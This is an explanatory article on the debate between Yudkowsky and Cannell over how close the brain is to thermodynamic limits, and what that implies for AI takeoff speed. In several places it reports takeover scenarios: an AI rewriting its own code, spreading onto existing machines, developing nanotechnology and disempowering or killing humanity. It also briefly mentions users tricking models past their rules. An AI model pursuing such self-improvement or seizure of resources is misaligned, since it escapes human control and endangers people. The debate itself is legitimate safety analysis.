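# Brain efficiency claims in debates over superintelligence, nanotechnology and AI takeoff

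## The dispute and the physics it relies on

In arguments about artificial intelligence, brain efficiency means how much computing the human brain gets from its energy, volume and time, compared with the most any machine could get from the same resources. Forecasters of superhuman AI care about it because it affects what they expect from the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If physics allows a machine a million times better than the brain, engineers who matched the brain would still have a great deal of room to improve, and much better minds would seem easy to build. If the brain already works close to the limit, they would have little room left, and much better minds would seem hard to build.

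Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell have done most of the arguing. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long written about the dangers of AI, holds that brains and cells fall far short of what physics allows. Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neuroscience, deep learning and the programming of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems), holds that both come close to the practical limits. They argued on LessWrong, an online forum, so most of the record is essays and comment threads. Few journal papers address the dispute directly.

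### How the dispute ran

The dispute began as a side issue in an argument about AI forecasting. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a 169-page report that forecast advanced AI partly from estimates of how much computing brains and evolution had used. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the report's headline result as a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. On 1 December 2021, Yudkowsky (2021) attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He also estimated that the brain, as a computer, is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Later exchanges usually round this up to "six orders" of magnitude, or a factor of a million.

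Cannell objected in the comments that the energy cells use to copy DNA is within a factor of ten of the physical minimum, so biology can evidently get near that limit. Yudkowsky answered that human engineers can use strong chemical bonds that evolution mostly doesn't. Cannell then said he probably would not have commented if Yudkowsky had put the gap at one to three orders of magnitude. In January 2022 he set out his case at length in *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell 2022), concluding that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be on 10 watts.

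The argument resumed in April 2023, when Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) used this analysis to dispute Yudkowsky's prediction that AI will probably kill everyone. On 24 April the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), which accused Cannell of passing off engineering difficulties as laws of physics. Cannell responded three days later with *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), "foom" being Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff driven by an AI improving itself. By July a small prize contest had drawn more than a hundred comments on Cannell's physics. Since then the subject has mostly come up in passing. In June 2025, for instance, comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, a new essay about fast takeoff, linked to Cannell's 2023 post.

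### Bits, erasure and heat

Both sides measure efficiency mainly as energy per operation. They express very small energies in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Erasing a bit is the operation whose minimum energy is best understood.

A machine has to store a bit, which is one yes-or-no choice, in an object with two stable states, such as a particle that sits in one of two hollows. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer asked how much energy it takes to reset such an object, meaning to put it in the state "zero" whatever its previous state. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) retell his argument in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon*. If you know which hollow holds the particle, you can reset it with no net use of energy. You leave the particle alone if it is already in the right hollow; otherwise you push it over the hump and recover the energy by braking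 it on the far side.

The trouble starts when one procedure has to work without that knowledge. Two different starting states then end up as the same state. Run the process backwards and a single state would have to turn into two different ones, and mechanics without friction forbids this, since a particle with a given position and speed has only one future. The surroundings therefore have to take part, and counting tells us by how much. A bit that could equally well be zero or one has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. (Entropy measures how many arrangements are open to a system.) After the reset the bit's entropy is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit lost, and at temperature T that means they receive heat of at least

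kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules (0.0179 eV) at 300 kelvin, a warm room, and 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules (0.0185 eV) at 310 kelvin, body temperature. The difference is about 3%, so the choice of temperature doesn't affect the dispute.

Experimenters have tested the limit directly. In the first test, they held a silica bead two micrometres across in a laser trap with two wells, lowered the barrier between the wells, and tilted the trap so that the bead ended in the chosen well wherever it had started. They averaged the heat released over more than 600 cycles. The more slowly they ran this erasure, the closer the heat came to kT ln 2.

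### Reversible and irreversible computers

Landauer's limit is the minimum heat released for each bit of information lost, and ordinary arithmetic loses information all the time. If an adding machine outputs only "four", its inputs could have been one and three or two and two. Adding two eight-bit numbers and keeping only an eight-bit total turns sixteen bits into eight, so the sum releases at least eight Landauer limits of heat, about 0.14 eV at room temperature. A machine that outputs the difference as well as the sum loses no information, because a sum of four and a difference of two can only come from three and one.

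The physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done reversibly, without discarding information. His machine records every step on a spare tape. After finishing, it copies the answer elsewhere and runs the calculation backwards, which returns the spare tape to blank and leaves only the original input and the copied answer. This takes extra memory and roughly twice as many steps, and the machine must run slowly to waste little energy.

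A reversible computer would avoid discarding information and would also recover most of the energy in its signals. Today's chips do neither. A chip charges a wire to mark a "one" and later drains the charge, losing its energy as heat. Brains behave much the same way. A neuron signals by letting charged atoms (ions) flow across its membrane, then spends energy pumping them back. Machines that discard information and signal energy at each step are called irreversible, or "conventional" in this debate. Their minimum energy use is above kT ln 2, because a signal must be strong enough to be distinguished reliably from thermal noise. One of the main disputes in 2023 was how far above.

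Whether reversible computers will ever be practical is a separate question. In a comment under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell described the field as more or less one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records the physicist's view that statistical physicists give the idea little attention because they think it a non-starter. These reports of where experts put their effort suggest that reversible machines are unlikely to be practical soon, but they leave open what a much more capable engineer might manage. DaemonicSigil's objection to Cannell rests largely on the difference between near-term prospects and what such an engineer could do.

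### The brain in figures

The disputants mostly agree on the raw numbers.

| Quantity | Usual figure |
|---|---|
| Power | 10 to 20 watts (Cannell uses 10) |
| Neurons | about 80 billion |
| Synapses, the junctions between neurons | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ (Cannell uses 2 × 10¹⁴) |
| Average firing rate | about 0.5 spikes per second |
| Fastest firing | about 200 per second, 1,000 in rare types |
| Fastest signals along a nerve fibre | about 100 metres per second |

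A modern chip switches about a billion times a second, far faster than neurons fire. The brain makes up for this with its many synapses, which all work at once. Yudkowsky cites the 100-step rule, a rule of thumb from neuroscience that whatever a brain does in the time it takes to recognise something must take no more than about a hundred sequential steps.

The energy per synaptic event follows from the table. Cannell's 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, give 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. At 10 watts, each event uses an average of 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 600,000 eV, which is about 34 million times the Landauer limit at body temperature. At 20 watts the ratio doubles, and with 10¹⁵ synapses at 10 watts it drops to about 7 million.

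These ratios may make the brain look less efficient than it is, because they compare the total energy used in a synaptic event with the energy needed to erase one bit, and a synaptic event surely does more than that. Cannell treats it as a fairly low-precision analog multiplication, which he says needs thousands of electronvolts even in an efficient machine. The power figure is also debatable. The preprint *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020) attributes only a small fraction of the brain's power to computation in the cortex itself. Estimates of the brain's distance from the limit can therefore differ by several orders of magnitude, even when the measurements are not in dispute, depending on what counts as an operation and how much of the brain's power is included.

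### Four questions under one name

Much of the dispute arose because people used the word "limit" to mean different things. They were debating at least four questions, and answering one settles very little about the others.

Thermodynamics by itself sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for moving it. DaemonicSigil illustrates this with a hard drive full of data drifting through space, which carries its bits any distance without using energy. The brain does badly by this standard, and hardly anyone disputes it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and gave the example of biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Cannell accepts the point. When a commenter complained that he kept saying, without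 qualification, that the brain was near "thermodynamic efficiency limits", he agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

That qualifier changes the question to how good an irreversible machine could get within limits on its size, heat and running time. Improving such a machine in one respect usually makes it worse in another. One of Cannell's examples of this kind of trade-off is a heavier car, which protects its passengers better but burns more fuel. Cannell claims that the brain lies near the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. He notes that Yudkowsky's figure of half a million could describe the gap to this frontier or the gap to the limits for reversible computers. Cannell thinks the figure is wrong if it describes the gap to the frontier. He agrees with it if it describes the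 gap to the reversible limits, but then it no longer shows that a vastly better brain is within easy reach. Wolpert remarked in 2020 that the brain uses so much of the body's energy that one should presume evolution has optimised it hard, but we can't infer from this how close the brain is to the frontier.

Neither kind of limit determines how many operations a task needs. Vaniver, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, gave the example of long multiplication. A pocket calculator uses much less energy than a person to multiply two four-digit numbers because its circuits fit the task, while the brain has to imitate a calculator with machinery that evolved for other work. In principle, the efficiency of the algorithm could matter far more than that of the hardware. In addition to his claim about ions and heat, Yudkowsky claims that the brain's software is less than 1% efficient. *Brain Efficiency*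 covers the brain's low-level circuits and how much data the brain needs to learn, but Cannell explicitly leaves out the methods of thinking that people learn.

A buyer with enough money can make up for inefficient computing by buying more hardware and power. One respondent to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* accepted Cannell's physics but pointed out that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". A human brain has to run on 10 or 20 watts, whereas a one-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as a hundred million brains use. Cannell had said something similar in December 2021, in his first exchange with Yudkowsky. He expected AI to outcompete human brains through scale, speed and power, and thought energy efficiency would matter little.

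## The argument that an inefficient brain leaves room for far better minds

Yudkowsky's claim that the brain falls half a million times short of the thermodynamic limit takes up only a couple of sentences in a very long essay about forecasting. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with a series of people who tried to use facts about biology to predict when human-level AI would arrive. The claim supports one step of his argument, and he never shows how he got the number.

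### The forecasts under attack

The first opponent is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 he estimated, from what the retina does, that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and he expected supercomputers to reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Readers who went back to Moravec's book objected that he expected human-equivalent power on a personal computer only around 2030, so the dialogue's version of his argument is easier to refute than the original. The next opponents are the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and an unnamed person on the internet, who added up all the computing that brains had done during evolution and got about 10⁴³ operations.

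Cotra's 2020 report is the last target. As Yudkowsky summarises it, she estimated how many parameters (adjustable numbers) an artificial neural network would need to match a brain, how many examples it would have to learn from, and how much computing the training would take. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing, assuming that hardware keeps getting cheaper and that better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years. According to Astral Codex Ten, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

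Yudkowsky makes the same objection to all of these forecasts. The date AI arrives depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind needs at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He compares their method to a forecast based on power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI for the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computing operations just as differently.

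A forecaster could still treat the brain as a lower bound on the computing needed to produce a mind. Evolution needed something like 10⁴³ operations. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, needs about ten orders of magnitude fewer, and on this view new ideas will presumably keep reducing the number until it reaches the computing that a single brain does. Yudkowsky offers this picture himself as a less bad way to reason from biology, but he doesn't believe the drop ends there. He is confident that a builder who understood minds could match a human with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He likes to imagine a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995, and the brain's inefficiency is one of his main reasons for thinking that such a textbook could exist.

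The character who speaks for Open Philanthropy complains that Yudkowsky calls the 2050 forecast both worthless and too late, when a worthless estimate shouldn't err in a known direction. Yudkowsky concedes that "there's some justice to that". He answers that the biological estimate gives very little information about dates, and that he expects AI sooner for other reasons.

### From ATP synthase to software

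He argues that the brain can be beaten partly because fast serial machines can imitate slow parallel ones more easily than the reverse, which is a point about speed, not heat. His other reason is that biology is "simply not that efficient", and for this he argues from thermodynamics.

Yudkowsky begins with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. He grants that it may be close to 100% efficient, because it is over 1.5 billion years old and all metabolism depends on it, so it has long been under strong selection. Neurons are younger. They have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again, and as a result, he writes, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. But neurons are still far older than the "software" of general intelligence,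 which evolved very recently. Yudkowsky reasons that if evolution left neurons so far from their limit, the software must be very inefficient too. He puts it below 1% of the theoretical maximum, without a calculation, and says this should be obvious to a person who knows biology.

The two shortfalls multiply, because one is in the energy per operation and the other is in the number of operations. If both figures were right, a mind equal to a human one could in principle run on a few tenths of a microwatt, 50 million times less power than a brain uses.

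They are also independent, since reducing the energy each spike uses would not change how many spikes a thought takes. Yudkowsky wanted a conclusion about the number of operations. The heat figure therefore supports it only as an example of how far evolution's designs can fall short, and only if the shortfall is due to poor design. If anything that sends signals quickly through wet tissue has to lose about as much heat as a neuron does, the gap would reflect a limit of wet tissue, and nobody could infer from it how good the brain's software is. Cannell's reply to Yudkowsky comes close to this argument.

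Selection on the brain's energy use has been strong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on how quickly an AI could improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that evolution balances the body's uses of energy, so an extra unit of ATP should bring roughly the same reproductive benefit whether it goes to the immune system or to the brain. The brain uses about 20% of the body's ATP, so a mutation that allowed the same thinking with less energy would bring a large benefit. Yet selection works by small changes to things that cells already build. It could bring neurons close to the best that such changes can reach and still leave them very far from the best that physics permits, so strong selection is consistent with either side's position.

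### How good ATP synthase is

ATP synthase sits in a membrane with protons concentrated on one side. As the protons flow through the enzyme, they turn a rotor, and each full turn makes three molecules of ATP. In animals a turn takes eight protons. Textbook values are about 0.18 eV released per proton and 0.45 to 0.5 eV stored per ATP, so the enzyme takes in about 1.44 eV per turn and stores 1.35 to 1.5 eV. These values aren't precise enough to determine the loss, but it is clearly small. When the proton supply fails, the enzyme runs backwards and uses up ATP to pump protons, as one would expect of a machine that works close to equilibrium.

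So Yudkowsky's figure holds up for the enzyme. The cell as a whole is less efficient, capturing only about half the energy in sugar as ATP. The age he gives is, if anything, too low, because bacteria and archaea have related enzymes, which suggests that the family dates to a very early ancestor.

The comparison with neurons is looser. ATP synthase converts energy from one form to another, and its efficiency is the share of the energy that ends up in the new form. A neuron processes signals, so its efficiency depends on how much more heat it releases than an ideal machine doing the same task, and measuring it requires defining that task first. The parts of a neuron that convert energy are also efficient. The pump that restores the ion imbalance across the membrane uses one ATP to move three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in, and it stores most of the ATP's energy in that imbalance.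 The waste occurs when the neuron fires and ions flow back through open channels.

### Where half a million comes from

A brain that uses 10 watts and operates half a million times above the Landauer limit would do the equivalent of about 7 × 10¹⁵ bit erasures per second. At 20 watts, it would do about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky gives the brain 20 watts and mentions an estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he attributes to Open Philanthropy and doesn't believe. If each operation erases one bit, that estimate puts the brain about 670,000 times above the limit. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ puts it about 340,000 times above. Half a million lies between the two, so Yudkowsky probably did a similar calculation.

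Counting the ions gives a similar figure. Half a million Landauer limits is about 9,000 eV, the energy in some 18,000 molecules of ATP, which would pump about 55,000 sodium ions. A few thousand ions in each of ten or twenty stretches of fibre would add up to about that many.

But 10¹⁶ operations per second is a generous count. Yudkowsky's 2013 report gets it by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses by 100 firings per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the average rate is about 200 times lower, and the imaginary Moravec in the 2021 dialogue warns against this kind of multiplication. The brain looks less efficient under a more realistic count of synaptic events, but more efficient if each event is divided into smaller operations. The ratios below all assume 10 watts, body temperature and one erased bit per operation.

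| What counts as one operation | Operations per second | Energy per operation, in Landauer limits |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate from the retina | 10¹³ | 340 million |
| A synaptic event, low count | 10¹⁴ | 34 million |
| A synaptic event, high count | 10¹⁵ | 3.4 million |
| A synaptic event, if 10¹⁴ synapses all fired 100 times a second | 10¹⁶ | 340,000 |
| One neurotransmitter molecule crossing a synapse, at 10,000 per event | 10¹⁸ | 3,400 |

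The ratios differ by a factor of 100,000, although they all assume that the brain uses 10 watts. Thermodynamics alone doesn't determine which row is right, because the Landauer limit applies to erased bits, and nobody knows how many bits a brain has to erase to think. The assumption of one erased bit per operation is also doubtful, since adding two eight-bit numbers erases eight. If a synapse's analog multiplication needs the thousands of electronvolts that Cannell assumes, the brain uses at most a few hundred times the minimum energy.

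Yudkowsky wouldn't accept the bottom row. In the dialogue he ridicules the idea that every neurotransmitter molecule matters to intelligence, though he says he would be far less surprised to learn that slow changes in synaptic strength were doing important, resource-intensive work. In 2023 he cited the same 10,000 molecules per spike as evidence of waste.

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit and found that the brain could perform at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second, or 20 million per synapse. His value for the limit, 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, is less than half the standard one. The standard value gives about 8 million per synapse per second, or around 17 million per synaptic event at the average firing rate. The brain is wasteful if a synapse could do its job with far fewer than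 17 million erasures per event. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works, and so can't precisely state the problem of its thermodynamic efficiency.

### The claim in 2008 and 2013

Yudkowsky had used a similar number in late 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson online about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. In a post titled "True Sources of Disagreement", he wrote that neurons release around a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the minimum for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that it ought to be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without reversible or quantum computing. One reader replied that a million might be too low, and asked whether a synaptic operation uses more than 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. On Cannell's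 figures, it uses about 34 times that.

Five years later, in the 2013 report, Yudkowsky focused instead on algorithms, arguing that human thinking wastes most of its computing power. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second. If Kasparov's brain performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, it used about 3.5 million times as many and played worse. Yudkowsky notes that evolution never selected Kasparov's ancestors for chess. The example is therefore weak evidence about abilities evolution did select for, such as seeing or walking.

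He then added the losses from working in groups. People communicate through speech, spend years in school learning what others already know, and mostly don't work on the problems an AI would care about. He suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing as civilisation effectively applies to problems such as improving AI. He also expected an AI to improve itself by writing better algorithms and spreading onto existing machines, because new chip factories take too long to build. This version of the case for a fast takeoff hardly depends on how far chips can still improve, so Cannell's objection to the half-million figure weakens it much less than it weakens the 2008 argument.

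### Two readings of the limit

Readers of the 2021 essay interpreted "the thermodynamic limit" in two ways. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil took it to mean the best that any physical device could do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell quoted the passage and read it as a claim that conventional computers could beat the brain by six orders of magnitude.

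Yudkowsky's 2021 wording favours DaemonicSigil's reading. He sets no condition on the kind of machine, and he measures neurons against an enzyme that loses almost no energy. His larger point is also about what someone with far more knowledge could build, and that person wouldn't be limited to current chip designs. His sentence about ions fits either reading, because pumping them back is both a loss that a better device might avoid and a necessary part of sending signals along this kind of wire.

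Yudkowsky's 2008 wording favours Cannell. He said the million-fold speed-up would not need reversible computing, which makes it a claim about machines that discard information as they go. The arithmetic also favours Cannell. The Landauer limit wouldn't apply to the operations of a machine that erased almost no bits, so the brain's gap relative to that machine would not be half a million or any other fixed number.

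Taken literally, the figure measures how far the brain is from an idealised machine that erases one bit per operation and loses no other energy, even in its wires. A conventional computer can't reach that standard, though a good reversible one could in principle beat it. Yudkowsky most likely began with a comparison between irreversible machines and left out that qualification when he repeated the figure thirteen years later.

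If the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the best conventional machine, engineers who matched the brain would still have that much familiar progress ahead of them. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates of hardware improvement, though AI researchers might do it much faster. Progress on that scale would require computing with very little energy. Running a brain a million times faster on the same 10 watts would leave about 0.6 eV for each synaptic event on the low count in the table, or 0.06 eV on the high one. Those energies are 34 and 3.4 times the Landauer limit, and a synapse would have to use them to receive a signal, weight it and pass the result on. Cannell thinks that reliably erasing a single bit already takes about 50 times the limit, and that a synapse's work takes far more. His critics dispute both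 estimates.

The claim is safe if it compares the brain with the best possible device, but that device would be hard to build. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, reversible computing's most persistent advocate, said he knew of no fundamental limit on how far reversible machines could cut their energy losses at a given speed, though there might be one. He called the nearest existing examples rudimentary and thought the transition could take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, rigorously analyzed how efficient such computers could be. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), she found that they would give off much less heat than conventional computers but would always give off some. Cannell adds in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that reversible circuits are larger,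 more complex and less tolerant of noise.

On this second reading, the extra room exists, but the first AI to match a human would probably have to invent the machinery needed to use any of it, because it couldn't count on ordinary chip progress.

Neither reading settles Yudkowsky's disagreement with Cotra. His main objection to her forecast was that nobody knows how much computing a mind needs at a given level of knowledge about how to build one, and that would be true even if the brain released as little heat as any machine could.

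## The argument that an efficient brain means a slower takeoff

Cannell accepts Yudkowsky's premise that the gap between the brain and the physical limits shows how far hardware can still improve after AI reaches human level, since people define human-level AI by comparison with the brain. But he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about the size of that gap.

### From headroom to takeoff speed

If the brain is a million times less energy-efficient than practical limits allow, energy efficiency can double about twenty more times after AI matches the brain. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell expects Moore's law, the trend of chipmakers fitting more transistors onto a chip, to produce those doublings in about two decades, or much sooner if AIs do the engineering, which would make for a hard takeoff. In 2023 he gave a slower rate, comparing a millionfold gain in energy efficiency to the gap between Intel's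 286 processor and Nvidia's RTX 4090, which took the whole industry forty years to cross.

If the brain is already near the limits of efficiency, chipmakers will use up most of the possible improvement just matching it. An AI redesigning its own hardware would then have little left to gain, so takeoff would be slower.

The size of the gap also affects when AI arrives. If brains are very inefficient, human-level AI could come at almost any time, probably well before Moore's law slows down. If they are efficient, human-level AI becomes feasible only near the end of conventional chip progress. Cannell thinks that end is close. He has called the analysis an argument for short timelines, because a brain near the limits can't be doing much more computing than a current GPU.

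In 2022 Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized agents at about a kilowatt each, if researchers fully understood the brain. A kilowatt is a hundred times what a brain uses, so by his own figures the first human-level AI on such hardware could still become a hundred times more efficient before matching a person. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether efficiency could then improve by another factor of a million.

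### The verdict on each measure

Cannell judges the brain on five measures, and his confidence varies a good deal between them.

| Measure | Cannell's verdict | Margin he allows |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | Near the limit | About a factor of ten for a machine of the brain's size; a few orders of magnitude for a machine of any size |
| Space | Somewhat larger than necessary, partly for cooling | Probably 10 times too large in radius, at most about 100 |
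| Speed | Slow, but probably right for the energy budget | A million times slower than digital chips |
| Circuits (steps and components needed for a basic task) | Probably highly efficient | No figure |
| Data (experience needed to learn) | No evidence of inefficiency | No figure |

The takeoff argument depends most on the conclusion that the brain is energy-efficient for its size. Cannell bases this conclusion on estimates of the energy needed for a reliable bit, a synapse's multiplication and a signal travelling along a wire. It applies only to a brain of that size, because a smaller one would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell thinks shrinking is the only way a conventional machine could become orders of magnitude more efficient.

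His main evidence that the brain's circuits are efficient comes from vision. People recognise things in a tenth of a second to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, so the circuits can't be much longer than they need to be. He extends this to the whole cortex because he regards the cortex as one general-purpose learning system. He is less definite about how many neurons each step needs, and he says the case for inefficiency is quite strong for newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

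Cannell bases his conclusion about data efficiency on a comparison between people and the AI of 2022. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly 100 billion words, whereas an older person has encountered perhaps 10 billion. Cannell extrapolated that a model of that type would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level in the board game Go after about 40,000 games, which he estimates is also how many a professional plays in ten years. But AlphaZero examined at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a professional, so he concludes that the brain learns more from each one.

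These comparisons show that the brain learned better than the machines of the time, but not how close it comes to the best possible learner. Cannell's theoretical limit is that a learner can't test more candidate models than its computing allows, and he places both brains and deep learning in the best broad class by that standard. But such classes ignore constant factors, and a factor of a thousand would matter a great deal to a takeoff.

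### AI that resembles the brain

If the brain's design is close to the best available, AI developers who want cheap intelligence will end up with something similar. Cannell expects "neuromorphic" hardware, which, like synapses, keeps memory and processing in the same place, along with brain-like circuits and training somewhat like an education. He counts the success of deep learning, which uses artificial neurons, as evidence for this. He concludes that neuroscience and psychology will probably help safety research more than abstract philosophy and mathematics, and he urges anyone who wants to build benevolent AI to drop everything and learn how brains work.

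Vaniver, who had raised long multiplication in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, questioned drawing conclusions about design from the brain's efficiency. Birds travel many miles per calorie, but aeroplanes burn cheap fuel and fly much faster. The brain evolved when calories were scarce, but AI developers can buy electricity.

Cannell answered that an agent drawing a kilowatt would cost about $2,000 a year in power and cooling. Renting one would cost about $5,000 a year at the cheapest rates, and at least four times that on the GPUs that large companies use. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that $2,000 a year is nothing for a human-level AI. Cannell agreed that energy is probably not a tight constraint on the first such systems, though he expects its share of the cost to grow as chip progress slows. In 2023 he said energy would be a tight constraint on superintelligence. On this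 view, the economic pressure towards brain-like machines would be weak at first, and developers might reach human level with designs that borrow very little from the brain.

### The argument in 2023

Fifteen months later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell used the analysis to attack Yudkowsky's whole prediction, which he broke down into four assumptions:

1. The brain is inefficient hardware.
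2. The mind is inefficient software, a jumble of special-purpose mechanisms.
3. Engineers have enormous room to improve on both, especially through molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing molecules precisely.
4. The range of possible minds is vast and human minds fill a tiny corner of it, so an AI's mind will almost certainly be alien to us.

Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky a scenario in which an AI of about human level repeatedly rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient, develops nanotechnology, and kills everyone within days or hours. Cannell argues that if the first two assumptions fail, the AI has little room to improve itself, and that if the fourth fails, disaster is not the default outcome however fast the AI improves. He thinks all four are mostly wrong. The commenter habryka, who had proposed the factory-sized brain, objected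 that these aren't assumptions. In habryka's view, better hardware is one of many ways to get AIs much smarter than people, along with huge datacentres and faster clock speeds.

The fourth assumption concerns how much AI minds will differ from human ones, not energy. Yudkowsky had written that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Cannell's reply relies on distillation, in which engineers partially copy one neural network by training another to reproduce its outputs. The internet is a huge record of what human minds produce, so he considers training a language model on it to be a partial distillation of those minds. He points out that the models write poems and code, respond to flattery and struggle to multiply large numbers, much as people do. He admits that this does not show that AI will share human values by default. A commenter added that expressing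 human values is only a capability, and that users who trick models into ignoring their rules show how little it constrains them.

The sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines its target more narrowly. "Foom" now means that an AI goes from about one person's capability to a civilisation's in days or hours, and then disempowers humanity. Cannell calls this possible but unlikely. He measures intelligence by how strongly an agent's present choices can affect what it later observes, and suggests a rough ceiling on it:

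intelligence ≤ the smaller of (s × h × E) and (s × c × M)

Here, s is the intelligence obtained per arithmetic operation, h is operations per joule, E is the available energy, c is operations per dollar, and M is money. A foom requires the result to jump by many orders of magnitude almost at once.

The brain's energy efficiency bears directly on h. It also bears on c to some extent, because smaller transistors have made computing both cheaper and more energy-efficient. It doesn't limit E or M, which an AI could raise by taking over more machines. To limit those, Cannell needs a separate argument about the world's stock of GPUs. The brain's efficiency also doesn't limit s, the efficiency of the software, which he says is the source of most of the uncertainty about a very rapid jump.

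### Six claims and a gap

On 26 April 2023 a reader who had been impressed by the 2022 essay, and puzzled that so few people discussed it, offered money for a check of its physics in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. Cannell matched the sum. He also summarised his position, which in its final form has six claims:

1. Computers consist of simpler computers, down to elements a few nanometres across, and nobody can practically shrink them further.
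2. At that size thermal noise is strong enough that reliable, fast computing takes well over one Landauer limit per bit.
3. Each element either computes or passes a signal along. Reversible signalling is possible but costs so much in size or speed that neither brains nor chips use it.
4. Fully reversible computers are possible in theory, but they would be larger, slower and more sensitive to noise, and would still have to spend energy correcting errors.
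5. The brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers and makes reasonably good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy.
6. Chips are approaching the same frontier from a different direction, and their shrinkage is nearly over.

Cannell's first version had only the first four. A commenter basically accepted them all but said they came nowhere near supporting his conclusions about takeoff.

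Cannell granted that neither he nor Yudkowsky could prove the matter beyond doubt, but gave three reasons why the claims count against foom. The claims support the view that the brain is reasonably efficient, which undermines Yudkowsky's judgement that evolution did a poor job. They make nanotechnology an unlikely source of large gains. They also weaken the case for huge gains from software, because the process that optimised the brain's hardware also optimised its wiring and learning rules over the same period. The commenter replied that none of the four claims contained the word "brain". Cannell agreed that they were background and added the last two reasons.

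The argument depends most on its point about software, which is an inference from one product of evolution to another. That inference is strongest for the low-level learning machinery, which is about as old as neurons. It is much weaker for the methods people use to reason and do science, which *Brain Efficiency* leaves out.

### The missing qualifier

Readers also argued about what Cannell had claimed, partly because his wording varied. The conclusion of *Brain Efficiency* limits its comparison to conventional machines that have 10 watts, a radius of 10 centimetres set by the need for cooling, and about ten billion moments of experience to learn from. A footnote adds that a reversible or quantum computer could do much better. But the essay's energy section puts the brain within about a factor of ten of "fundamental thermodynamic/energy efficiency limits given its size". In *Contra Yudkowsky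 on AI Doom*, Cannell dismissed the figure of six orders of magnitude as the mistake of someone who doesn't seem to understand the Landauer limit.

The commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* who got Cannell to agree that he should say "conventional" also argued that Cannell's actual claim was that the brain is near the limit of what is possible unless someone makes progress on reversible computing. The commenter thought that leaving out this condition misleads people, because the claim is much less striking with it. Cannell had protested that it was tedious to repeat the caveat every time he used the word "computer".

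He conceded the point about his wording but denied that his conclusion needed the stronger claim. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who says that an upcoming nuclear test will set the atmosphere on fire. To answer that person, he said, he only has to show that this bomb won't do it, not that no future technology ever could. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario starts out on ordinary GPUs, and nobody has a working reversible computer for it to move to.

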